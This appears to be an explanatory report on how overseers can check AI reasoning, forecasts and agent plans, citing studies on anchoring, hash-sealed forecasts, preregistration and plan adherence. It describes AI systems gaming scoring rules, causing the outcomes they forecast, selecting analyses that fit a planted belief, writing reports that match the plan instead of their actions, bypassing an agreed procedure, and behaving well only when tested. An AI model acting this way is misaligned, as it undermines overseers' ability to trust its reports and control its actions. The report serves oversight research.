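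Better instructions may not solve the problem. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but the share that affected the answer barely changed, from 14.1% to 15.4%. The type of question mattered more. On made-up reviews with conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, three models whose steps had seldom mattered changed their answers 28% to 35% of the time when a step was removed. A designer who wants to know whether a model uses its reasoning should therefore test it on cases where the evidence conflicts.

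Some advocacy is visible in the text. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) classifies the faults in reasoning that supports a biased choice. The model may list only the advantages of its choice, or mention a drawback and dismiss it as "manageable" without explanation. It may exaggerate the dangers of the alternative, invent a compromise that the question didn't offer, or argue for one option and then abruptly pick the other. An overseer can look for these faults without knowing when the model chose its answer, but a skilled advocate would avoid them.

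Reasons that didn't produce an answer can still be useful, because the overseer can check their claims. A false premise weakens the case for the answer whether it appears before or after the answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a language model judge predicted how another model would answer a follow-up question. The judge tended to predict that the other model would repeat its original answer, and seeing that model's explanation generally reduced this tendency. An overseer who sees only an answer may anchor on it too.

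### When answering first locks in a mistake

The best-known evidence against answering first comes from models that are now old. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models began their responses with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 17% correctly.

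When GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave a wrong answer first, they supported it with false claims that they could usually identify as false in a separate conversation. GPT-4 answered that 9677 isn't prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. GPT-4 identified 87% of its false claims when shown them separately, and ChatGPT identified 67%.

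Zhang and colleagues attribute the first error to the limited computation a model can do before it writes a word. Testing whether a number is prime or tracing a route through a list of flights takes many steps, and a model that has to begin with "yes" or "no" can't write those steps down first. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Reasoning first didn't stop errors from spreading, though. In about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, it still made a false claim that it could recognize as false elsewhere.

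Jo found in July 2026 that an early answer can still be harmful. Jo asked Qwen3-8B one question 210 times, with various instructions: "The car wash is 100 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The user has to drive, because the car must be at the car wash. The model recommended walking in 194 of the 204 replies that made a recommendation. When the instructions required a fixed format with an "Action" slot, it was wrong every time.

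Longer reasoning barely helped. In one run, the model's reasoning covered the weather and the effort of walking and came close to the question of where the car was, but the model still wrote "Walk to the car wash" in the slot. Nine of the ten correct replies came with extended reasoning switched on, so it did sometimes lead to the right answer. These results come from one small model and one trick question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a 2026 study of the same question, similarly found that a prompt designed to structure the model's reasoning lost its benefit when other instructions made the model state its conclusion first. A designer should check whether a form or template forces an answer too early, even if nobody intended it as a commitment.

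In longer answers, each factual claim can influence the next. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that a false claim made the next one 8% more likely to be false in the smallest Qwen3 model tested, and 71% more likely in a model with 8 billion parameters. Hard topics would also make false claims cluster, but the effect remained when the analysis included only answers that mixed true and false claims.

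The larger model was more affected by its own mistakes, but it was still more accurate than the smallest model after both true and false claims. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that bigger models are less reliable. After a true claim, the smallest model's next claim was false 74% of the time, compared with 29% for the larger one. Together with the increases above, this implies error rates of about 80% and 50% after a false claim.

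Models trained to reason at length often recover better from errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that ordinary models made more errors on long tasks when their context contained their own earlier errors, and that making the models larger didn't help. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in their context was wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from detected failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step work. Ordinary models recovered better on a logic test that depends more on recognizing patterns.

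Recovery is harder when the mistake is in the reasoning itself. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted misleading or incorrect thoughts into models' reasoning. Telling the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted thought helped, but the models still reached at most about half their normal performance. A designer can't assume that a prompt to reconsider will undo an early error.

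### When answering first works better

Reasoning first isn't always the safer order. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both images and text on nearly 10,000 images from the Middle East and North Africa. Each image came with one true statement and two plausible but false ones, which might, for example, call a traditional dagger a hunting knife. The models judged each statement separately, either answering and then giving evidence, or reasoning and then answering.

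The researchers measured how often a model that had accepted the true statement also accepted at least one false one. The table shows the results for Modern Standard Arabic, where the differences were large. It also shows F1, a score out of 1 that falls when a model accepts false statements or rejects true ones.

| Model | False statement accepted, answer first | False statement accepted, reasoning first | F1, answer first | F1, reasoning first |
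|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11% | 15% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27% | 23% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 11% | 34% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| AIN | 35% | 66% | 0.84 | 0.61 |

Of the four models, all but Gemma accepted fewer false statements when they answered first, but only AIN's overall score clearly improved. Fanar-Oryx accepted fewer false statements partly because it accepted fewer statements overall, including true ones.

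Mousi and colleagues suggest that answering first keeps the model's answer based on the image, while reasoning first lets it bring in irrelevant background knowledge. They illustrate this with the statement that star anise "is commonly used in Middle Eastern cuisine and is visible" in a picture of chicken biryani. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "true" when it answered first. When it reasoned first, it identified the star anise but answered "false" because the spice is more typical of South and East Asian cooking. The researchers count this as an error, but the statement includes the claim that the spice is common in Middle Eastern cooking, so the model may have been judging both parts of the statement.

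They also found, more usefully for designers, that models accepted fewer false statements when they had to answer and then give evidence than when they only had to answer. For AIN in Modern Standard Arabic, the rate fell from 55% to 35%. The evidence came too late to affect the answer, so the instruction itself must have made the difference. The models also accepted somewhat fewer true statements, so being told to justify an answer seems to have made them more cautious in general.

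These results can be reconciled with those on prime numbers. A model can often judge what is in a picture without writing anything down, and further reasoning can lead it to change the question. But it can't test a large number for factors without writing out the steps. Answering first therefore suits judgements the model can make at once, while reasoning first suits answers it has to work out.

### Recording a first answer without anchoring the model

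A recorded first answer seems to combine the advantages of both orders, but the model may anchor on it. In their test with city latitudes, Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 12B, given no advice, was about as confident as it should have been when its first answer was hidden. When it could see that answer, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high, although it had learned nothing new.

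Hiding the model's first answer made it too easily swayed by advice against its choice. It changed its answer 85% of the time, compared with 39% when it could see the answer, and its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as the advice justified. Showing a model its first answer can therefore keep it from giving in too easily in a group discussion, but if the model will only reconsider the question alone, the overseer should keep a record of the answer and hide it from the model.

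*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that eight models were substantially more likely to endorse positions they had rejected when those positions were presented as their own earlier judgements. Even randomly chosen answers can influence a model. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models saw randomly chosen wrong answers before answering hard science questions, and more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers.

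A full written solution may be worse than a bare answer, because the model can copy the solution's approach as well as its conclusion. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a wrong solution written by another model, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. The table shows average results on difficult problems from four maths contests.

| Model | Accuracy with no draft | Accuracy with one wrong draft |
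|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

The strongest models lost little, while the weaker ones lost a great deal. In a number puzzle, the open models' new solutions resembled the structure of the wrong draft, even when the draft was labelled as wrong. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own work, but taking a majority vote among separate attempts improved its accuracy. For weaker models, a fresh attempt is safer than a revision.

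Visible revisions also depend on the model acting on what it notices. In *DERELAB* (2026), models drew a conclusion and then received new evidence that weakened it. GPT-5-mini recognized this effect 95.4% of the time but revised its answer correctly only 20.3% of the time. Switching on extended reasoning suppressed this bias in Qwen3-32B. An overseer can catch the mismatch by having the model state both its answer and the effect of each new piece of evidence. If the model states that the evidence weakens its conclusion but leaves the conclusion unchanged, the overseer should ask why.

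An overseer can avoid anchoring by getting the first answer from one copy of the model and the reasoned answer from another copy that isn't shown the first. The two may differ by chance, so one disagreement proves little about the reasoning. Agreement doesn't prove much either, because hiding the first answer can't correct a misconception that both copies share. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked models to answer questions directly and then again with full reasoning. Between 26% and 62% of the answers that were wrong at first came back unchanged, depending on the model and the test.

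When a model's early and final answers differ, the model is a poor judge of which is right. Shen and Yao took an answer from partway through Qwen3-8B's reasoning, at a point where the model was confident, and compared it with the final answer. When the two differed, they asked the model to choose between them without telling it which was which. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it 0% of the time on one test and 7% on another.

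They had more success with three other models, which solved the question without seeing either answer. If at least two of them agreed on a third answer, the system used that. Otherwise it used whichever of the original answers had more support. The system consulted the other models on only about 17% of questions, and raised average accuracy across seven tests by 3.1 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B. Some of the gain may come from consulting larger models. The method also checks only the questions on which the answer changed, so it misses every mistake the model makes early and keeps.

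## Sealing forecasts until the outcome is known

An overseer who can't judge an AI's answer directly can still check a forecast by waiting for the outcome. AI forecasts have become good enough that there may be no better ones to compare them with. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, notes that AI already forecasts geopolitical events better than people do. But waiting works only if the AI can't change or hide its forecast after the event.

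### From question to score

A sealed forecast goes through six steps:

1. The overseer fixes the question, a deadline for forecasts, and the source that will settle the outcome, in wording that leaves no room for argument.
2. The AI states a probability, such as 70%.
3. Software draws a long random secret, joins it to the forecast, and publishes a hash of the two.
4. After the deadline, the software reveals the forecast and the secret.
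5. Anyone who wants to check them computes the hash again and compares it with the published one.
6. After the event, the overseer scores the forecast.

Kocakir and Ugurdag proposed a hash as the fingerprint for the secret number in Bulls-and-Cows. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. An AI that has published the hash of "70%" therefore can't later pass off "90%" as its forecast.

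As in that game, the secret stops a rival from trying every possibility, which would otherwise be easy because there are only 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100. With a 32-byte secret, the rival would also have to guess which of 2^256 possible values was used. The software has to store the secret because the model can't.

An overseer who is only testing their own AI can skip the hash and keep the forecasts in a log that the AI can't edit. Hashing helps when outsiders have to trust the record, or when several AIs forecast the same event and must not copy each other.

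*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public forecasting contest for AI agents that uses this method. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The agents post their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. A program on the ledger checks the revealed forecasts and computes the scores.

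The hash covers the round number, the forecasts and the secret, but not the agent's identity. Unless another rule blocks duplicates, an agent could copy a rival's hash, wait for the rival to reveal its forecasts, and then reveal the same forecasts as its own. Adding the agent's identity to the hashed text would prevent this.

### Why honesty gives the best score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

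Suppose the AI believes that the event has probability q, but reports p. Its expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the AI reports, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. The AI therefore does best by reporting what it believes. If it believes 70%, it expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.25 if it reports 90%. A scoring rule that rewards honesty in this way is called proper.

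The proof assumes that the AI wants the lowest expected score and that its report doesn't affect q. If only the winner of a contest gets a prize, exaggerating can raise the AI's chance of winning, because an extreme forecast that turns out right beats an honest moderate one.

### How many forecasts a test needs

A Brier score depends on how hard the questions are, so Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compare each agent with the market. An agent's edge is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. If the market's forecast is 60% and the agent's is 80%, the edge is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 when the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 when it doesn't. Even if the true chance is 80%, the agent scores worse than the market on one such question in five, and its average edge is only 0.04.

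Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that, because luck matters so much, it takes 348 resolved forecasts, or about 50 rounds, to detect an average edge of 0.02. With that many forecasts, an agent with that edge would pass a significance test 80% of the time, and an agent with no edge would pass 5% of the time. They assume that each event is about as likely as not and that the agent's forecasts differ from the market's by 15 percentage points. The edge on a single question then has a standard deviation of 0.15, more than seven times the average they want to detect.

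By the same formula, an edge of 0.01 would take 1,392 forecasts to detect. That estimate is probably too high for a good forecaster, because the formula still assumes a 15-point difference from the market. An agent that always knew the true probability and had an edge of 0.01 would differ from the market by only 10 points. Luck would then affect its results less, so about 620 forecasts would be enough.

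The calculation also assumes the outcomes are independent. The contest favours heavily traded and trending questions, and several of those may depend on the same election or war, so a real test could need more forecasts.

The results section of *Foresight Arena* (version dated April 23, 2026) explains that the numbers come from a simulation and that model names such as "claude-opus-4-5" are placeholders. The results are therefore not evidence of how well any real model forecasts, although the introduction describes a live system and attributes all the results to forecasts recorded on the blockchain. The simulation illustrates the problem of sample size. After about 350 forecasts each, the three best simulated agents had edges of 0.003 to 0.005, too small to distinguish from luck.

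### Revealing only the successes

A matching hash proves that nobody changed the forecast, but not that it was the only one sealed. Suppose someone seals ten sets of random guesses about five coin flips and later reveals only the best set. Each set has a 1/32 chance of being perfect, so the chance that at least one is perfect is 1 − (31/32)^10, or about 27%. Someone who seals all 32 possible sets is certain to have a perfect one.

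The overseer therefore has to know how many forecasts the AI sealed. It can accept only one per question and give the worst possible score, 1, to any forecast the AI doesn't reveal. In Foresight Arena, agents also reveal their forecasts soon after the deadline, before the outcome is known, so they can't choose to hide the wrong ones.

These rules fail if one operator can enter many agents. Anyone with a blockchain address can join Foresight Arena, and the limit of one commitment per round applies to each agent separately. If an operator enters 20 agents that have no edge and guess independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 5% test. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say agents can't selectively report their records, but an operator can still choose which agent to advertise.

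An AI can also improve its average score by choosing easy questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster may do better by skipping a question even when it knows the exact probability. If its average Brier score is 0.16, answering a question with a 50% chance will worsen that average, since even an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.25. To improve its average, it should answer only questions with a probability below 20% or above 80%.

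The overseer can keep the AI from skipping questions by requiring an answer to every one. It can also add up the AI's edges over the market instead of averaging its Brier scores. An AI that reports what it believes never expects a negative edge, so skipping a question can't raise its expected total.

### Outcomes the AI already knows

Sealing shows when the AI made its forecast, but not what information it had at the time. The outcome may have been in a model's training data, and an agent that forecasts whether its code will pass a test may already have run the test.

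Vivalt tested AI forecasts of economics experiments by having models predict the results from the researchers' published plans. The experiments were already over, so the results could have been in the models' training data or online. Vivalt therefore used only papers whose findings first became public after the end of each model's training data, as reported by its developer, and gave the models no web access.

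The models also had to flag any result they remembered. They flagged none from the 39 papers that met the date requirement, but they did flag some from papers Vivalt had excluded because their findings were already public. The models can therefore report at least some of what they remember. Vivalt also checked whether the conclusions depended on the papers with the most accurate forecasts, where a leak would be most likely.

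GPT-6 Astra's forecasts had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome on 862 questions from 21 papers, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. The forecasts seem to contain real information, but showing this took a lot of screening. Most of that screening would have been unnecessary if the models had sealed their forecasts before the experiments began.

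### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose an AI publicly forecasts the chance that a bank will fail. If it forecasts 0%, the real chance is 20%, and every 10 points added to the forecast scare away enough depositors to raise the real chance by 5 points. If the AI forecasts 40%, the real chance is also 40%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point, because it matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

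The fixed point has an expected Brier score of 0.24. The AI can do better by forecasting 0%, which lowers the real chance to 20% and the expected score to 0.20. The AI knows this forecast is false, but it gets a better score because the forecast makes the outcome easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score generally doesn't match the forecaster's beliefs. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they can design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that the forecaster still believes after making it. No scoring rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

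A forecaster that doesn't try to exploit its influence may still reach a fixed point. Suppose the AI treats the bank's current chance of failure as given and tries to match it. If it starts at 0%, it will revise its forecast to 20%, then 30%, then 35%, approaching 40%. Whether an AI exploits its influence may therefore depend on its training as well as the scoring rule.

The overseer could keep a forecast sealed until after the event so that the AI can't improve its score by influencing readers, but then the forecast can't help anyone make a decision. A design known as a counterfactual oracle seals only some forecasts, chosen by lottery after the AI has committed to all of them. The overseer can use the others but scores only the sealed ones, so the AI still can't improve its score by influencing readers. The drawback is that the AI forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its forecast,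 even when the overseer will read it and act on it.

When the forecast will inform a decision, the overseer can ask for a separate forecast for each option. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies scoring rules for such forecasts. If the overseer funds a project, it never learns what would have happened without the money, so it can score only the forecast for funding. An AI that wants the project funded could make the forecast for not funding it as pessimistic as it likes.

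*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for forecasters who have a stake in the decision. To stay honest, such a forecaster must stand to lose more from a false forecast than it would gain from getting the decision it wants. That is hard to ensure when the overseer doesn't know what the AI wants.

Sealing also doesn't stop an agent from making its own forecast come true. If an agent believes there is a 50% chance that a server will crash, it expects a Brier score of 0.25. If it can crash the server itself, it can forecast 100%, cause the crash, and get a perfect score of 0. Sealing may make this harder to notice, because nobody knows which outcome the agent wants. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for using their forecasts to manipulate events, and proposes a class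 of rules that avoids this in a model where the user can audit. A simpler precaution is to reward an agent only for forecasts about events it can't influence.

The benchmark needs the same protection. An operator in Foresight Arena could trade on Polymarket just before the deadline to push the price away from a sensible value, which would make their agent look better by comparison. The contest favors heavily traded markets, where this is expensive.

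### Asking a model to predict its own behaviour

A model can influence its own behaviour, so overseers should not reward it for predicting that behaviour. Its predictions can still help them decide how far to trust what the model says about itself.

The overseer could describe a coding task with tests that are easy to cheat on, and ask the model how likely it is to cheat. The overseer then seals the answer, gives the task to many fresh copies of the model, and counts how many cheat. If the model's answer was 2% but 15 of 100 copies cheat, the overseer shouldn't rely on the model's assurances about such tasks. The result doesn't show whether the answer was a lie or a mistake.

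An overseer can test one prediction thoroughly by repeating this task hundreds of times, which it couldn't do with an election. The copies of the model doing the task must not see the prediction, or they might act to match it. A model that recognizes the test could also predict that it will behave well, do so during the test, and cheat later. Even a perfectly accurate prediction doesn't mean the model behaves well, since it might predict that it will cheat 90% of the time and then do so.

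The overseer should also ask a different model to make the same prediction from the same description. If the two predictions are equally accurate, the first model hasn't shown any special knowledge of itself.

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) describes a related case, in which the coding agent Claude Code ran experiments on how neural networks represent fluid flow and recorded probabilities for the results in advance. For the main result of the third study, it gave a 60% chance of a pass, 20% of a partial pass and 20% of a failure, and the result was a partial pass. The squared errors of this forecast add up to 1.04, which is worse than the 0.67 it would have scored by giving each result a one-third chance. The agent also predicted, with probabilities of 85% and 90%, that the two sets of control models would behave as the plan expected, and both predictions came true.

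Three predictions are far too few to judge the agent's ability. The agent also ran the experiments, so it might have influenced the results. Modgil limited this risk by approving the rules in advance and having a frozen script apply them to test data it opened only once.

Predictions based on measurements of a model can also fail. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) used 31,824 queries to measure how a small model responds to messages from others. From this, Fukushima predicted that a group of 32 copies would not get stuck on a wrong answer if each copy read messages from fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 on average. In 1,414 group discussions, the correct side won less than half the time, whatever share of the group had started out correct. Because the recorded prediction gave a specific number, Fukushima could not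 present this result as a success. Fukushima traced the failure to the wording of the claims, which had made the model lean towards one side before it read any messages.

### Preregistering research by AI agents

Fukushima's recorded prediction is an example of preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plans before they see the results. Preregistration is mainly meant to prevent p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. An AI agent can try a hundred analyses in minutes, so an overseer needs to know whether the agent chose the one it reports because of its result.

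Agents may do this without being told to cheat, as Miao, Pritchard and Zou found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026). They gave copies of Claude Code the same data and the same question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They also gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief about the answer, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and chose one to report.

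Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite results. Their results still differed even after the researchers shuffled the immigration data so that it had no connection with people's attitudes. However, a different AI found no major errors in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human reviewers approved 31 of the 40 reports they checked. An overseer who read only the final report would usually have no reason to object.

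In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap between their results grew as they used earlier rounds to decide what to try next, and grew again when they chose which analysis to report. Locking the plan before the first round might therefore remove much of the bias, although an agent could still choose a plan it expected to support its belief.

The plan would have to be detailed, because similar gaps remained when Miao and colleagues fixed only the quantity that the agents had to estimate. It should also fix the rule for turning the numbers into a conclusion. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents were told to choose the defensible analysis whose result best fitted the hypothesis. Their estimates changed little, but one agent's verdicts shifted towards the hypothesis.

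If nobody locked a plan in advance, the overseer can use agents to estimate how unusual a reported result is. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration question from agents for about $100 and compared them with human researchers' reported results. About 13.5% of the human results were as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the agents' results.

Experiments on AI agents have the same weakness, because researchers can easily rerun them with different models, prompts or settings. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for recording these choices in advance.

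### Who can verify the date

Preregistration is more convincing if an outsider can check when the researchers wrote the plan.

| Where the record is kept | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|
| A hash in the researchers' own files | The plan matches the hash, but both could be recent |
| A dated commit in the researchers' own repository | The order of changes, if nobody rewrote the history |
| A hash signed by an outside timestamp service | The plan existed by a certain time |
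| A public registry | The plan existed by a certain time, and anyone can look for other plans by the same researchers |

A local hash mainly protects researchers from their own mistakes. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), the code won't run if the plan no longer matches its hash. But anyone who controls the plan and the hash can change the plan and compute a new hash, so the paper avoids the word "preregistration". *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) also says that its frozen plan was not in a public registry.

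Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, call their record "stated predictions" because no third party can verify that they didn't alter it. They had predicted that 60% to 90% of the obligations they extracted from Article 50 of the EU AI Act would bind an AI system directly. They measured 39.3% and reported the miss, which makes the record more believable, since someone who rewrote predictions afterwards would probably have corrected that one.

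The exact time can matter a great deal. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) settled the final form of its main analysis five minutes before committing its first results. With a gap that short, a reader has to trust both the clock and the researchers' word that they hadn't looked at the results before committing them.

*Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) meets a higher standard. Two outside services signed a hash of its plan along with the time, so the researchers didn't have to publish the plan. But a timestamp can't show what researchers already knew. They had seen some results from the test questions before freezing the plan, and later had to qualify the plan's statement that they had never used those questions for any decision. Someone could also timestamp ten plans and publish only the one that worked, though a public registry makes this easier to notice.

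Departing from a registered plan also has to have consequences. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, registered the last of their four studies with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. They failed to record certain hashes before the first replication run, so they treated all the study's results as descriptive rather than as tests of their hypotheses. An AI agent may not be so strict with itself, so its overseer should keep the plan and the hash where the agent can't edit them, and decide in advance what happens if the agent departs from the plan.

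### Whether preregistration reduces selective analysis

The most direct test would give the same agents the same data, with and without a locked plan. Researchers don't seem to have run this test yet, so the evidence is indirect.

Ordinary preregistration works because the data don't exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that this protection is lost when a researcher labels the data with an existing language model, because the researcher can secretly try prompts until one gives the desired result and then preregister it. They propose registering the whole procedure and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

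Thomas and colleagues tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, the models labeled peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-written. In the other, they judged on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets. They also preregistered a test on a model that didn't exist yet, which turned out to be Grok 4.20. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

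Luck may explain much of the result for the diets. The researchers counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 cases. A model that answered at random would reach that threshold 31% of the time, so about 69% of its false effects would disappear on the next attempt. The method would still be useful, because p-hacking often means repeating an analysis until luck produces the desired result. But this task provides little evidence that a prompt designed to manipulate one model will fail on the next model.

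*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that locks the plans of AI agents that analyse brain scans. The agent first specifies which groups it will compare, what it will measure, which factors it will adjust for, and what would count as success. Software hashes and locks this plan before reading any outcome data. Ordinary code then runs the analysis, and fixed rules determine whether the agent may report the result.

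The researchers tested the system on 150 claims with deliberate flaws, such as a difference between patients that their scanners could have caused. It accepted at most 3% of these claims, while the alternatives, which included AI judges, accepted 23% to 38%. But every method evaluated the same locked claims, so the comparison shows the value of the fixed rules, not of locking the plan. The test also favoured the system, because the researchers chose flaws that its rules were designed to catch. At its strictest setting, the system rejected 59% of the claims that published research supports, mostly because the effects did not appear in a second dataset.

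The system also lets the agent correct a bad plan. The original plan keeps its failing verdict, but the agent can submit a revised plan for testing the same question on the same data. The system counts every attempt and requires stronger evidence as the number grows. After ten tests, a result must meet a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%. Any plan that passes then gets a final test on data the system had held back.

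In one case, an agent claimed that a fluid-filled part of the brain is larger in older people. The system rejected the claim because the agent hadn't adjusted for the version of the software that processed the scans, which was related to the people's ages. The agent added the software version to its plan, and the revised claim passed on both the original and the held-back data.

Wei and colleagues repeated this process with 215 rejected claims. Of the revised plans that reached the final test, 17% passed when the system's feedback to the agent identified the rule a claim had broken, compared with 7% when the feedback showed only that the claim had failed.

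## Holding agents to the plans they declare

A research agent can lock its analysis plan before it sees the data. An agent that repairs software or handles email can also record a plan, but its steps change things outside the conversation, so the overseer needs to catch a bad step before the agent takes it. The usual procedure has five stages:

1. The agent studies the task without changing anything and writes a plan.
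2. The overseer approves, edits or rejects the plan.
3. The agent starts work, and software that it can't edit logs every action.
4. Software or a person matches the actions to the steps of the plan.
5. When an action doesn't match, the overseer's rule determines whether to block it, allow it with a recorded reason, or hold it until the overseer approves a new plan.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a "plan mode" for the first two stages. *Osprey* (2025) applies the idea to agents that control particle accelerators. Operators can approve, edit or reject each step before the agent uses any tool.

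An overseer can also approve limits and let the agent choose the steps. The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) asks a scientist to approve the samples it may use, the method and a maximum number of instrument runs. It then chooses its own experiments, and software checks each one against those limits.

### What a plan adds to a log of actions

A log of an agent's actions doesn't show what the agent left out. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes an agent that planned to change a bookmark manager's server, website and mobile app, but stopped after the server. Its work passed all of the researchers' tests, which didn't cover the website or the app. Comparing the work with the plan revealed the omission.

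The agent's own summary can't replace this comparison. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A useful summary leaves out most details, so this isn't dishonest in itself. But the further an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the actions. The study compared only broad types of action, such as reading and editing, but it suggests that reports are least reliable when an overseer most needs to know about a departure.

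An agent's agreement to follow a procedure is also weak evidence that it will do so. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to an instruction about how to do its task in ten out of ten trials, then bypassed it every time. Taking away the tools that let models delegate the work raised compliance from 0% to 75%, which suggests that blocking departures from a procedure can work even when an agent's promise to follow it does not.

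### Getting people to review the plan

Approval means little if the overseer doesn't read the plan. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom described skimming plans or limiting the time they spent on them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

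The researchers built a review tool, Waypoint, that separates a plan's assumptions, main decisions and conditions for completion so that a reviewer can comment on each. Sixteen developers reviewed one plan with Waypoint and another in an ordinary plan mode. Agents then carried out all 32 plans unsupervised. They followed 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added to the Waypoint plans, but only 11 of the 18 added to the ordinary ones. In six of the seven failures in the ordinary plans, the agent skipped tests, skipped final checks, or did not deliver work in small stages as it should have. All 32 results still passed the researchers' tests.

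Better review may not explain the whole difference, because the developers asked for different things with and without Waypoint, and Waypoint also told the agent to check whether each condition had been met and record the evidence. Reviewing and revising a plan took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 without it, and the developers did no better with it on a quiz about the plan and the code.

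### How closely agents follow their plans

Users often complain about agents that depart from plans. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies 763 user reports, 11.5% of its total, as departures from the expected course, such as an agreed plan. Only 35 reports concerned agents that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. Complaints don't show how often either problem happens, because people seldom report tasks that went well.

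*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents follow their own plans. Three models wrote plans for tasks from four benchmarks, then worked one action at a time with the plan in view but nothing to enforce it. A run counted as following the plan if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, even if it also took other actions. The ranges show the lowest and highest averages among the three models.

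| Benchmark | Runs that followed the plan |
|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 42–68% |
| Software fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |

The WebArena range is uncertain because the paper's text gives 66% to 69%. On household tasks, the models followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Some of this drop occurs because a single missed step fails a run, and longer plans have more steps to miss.

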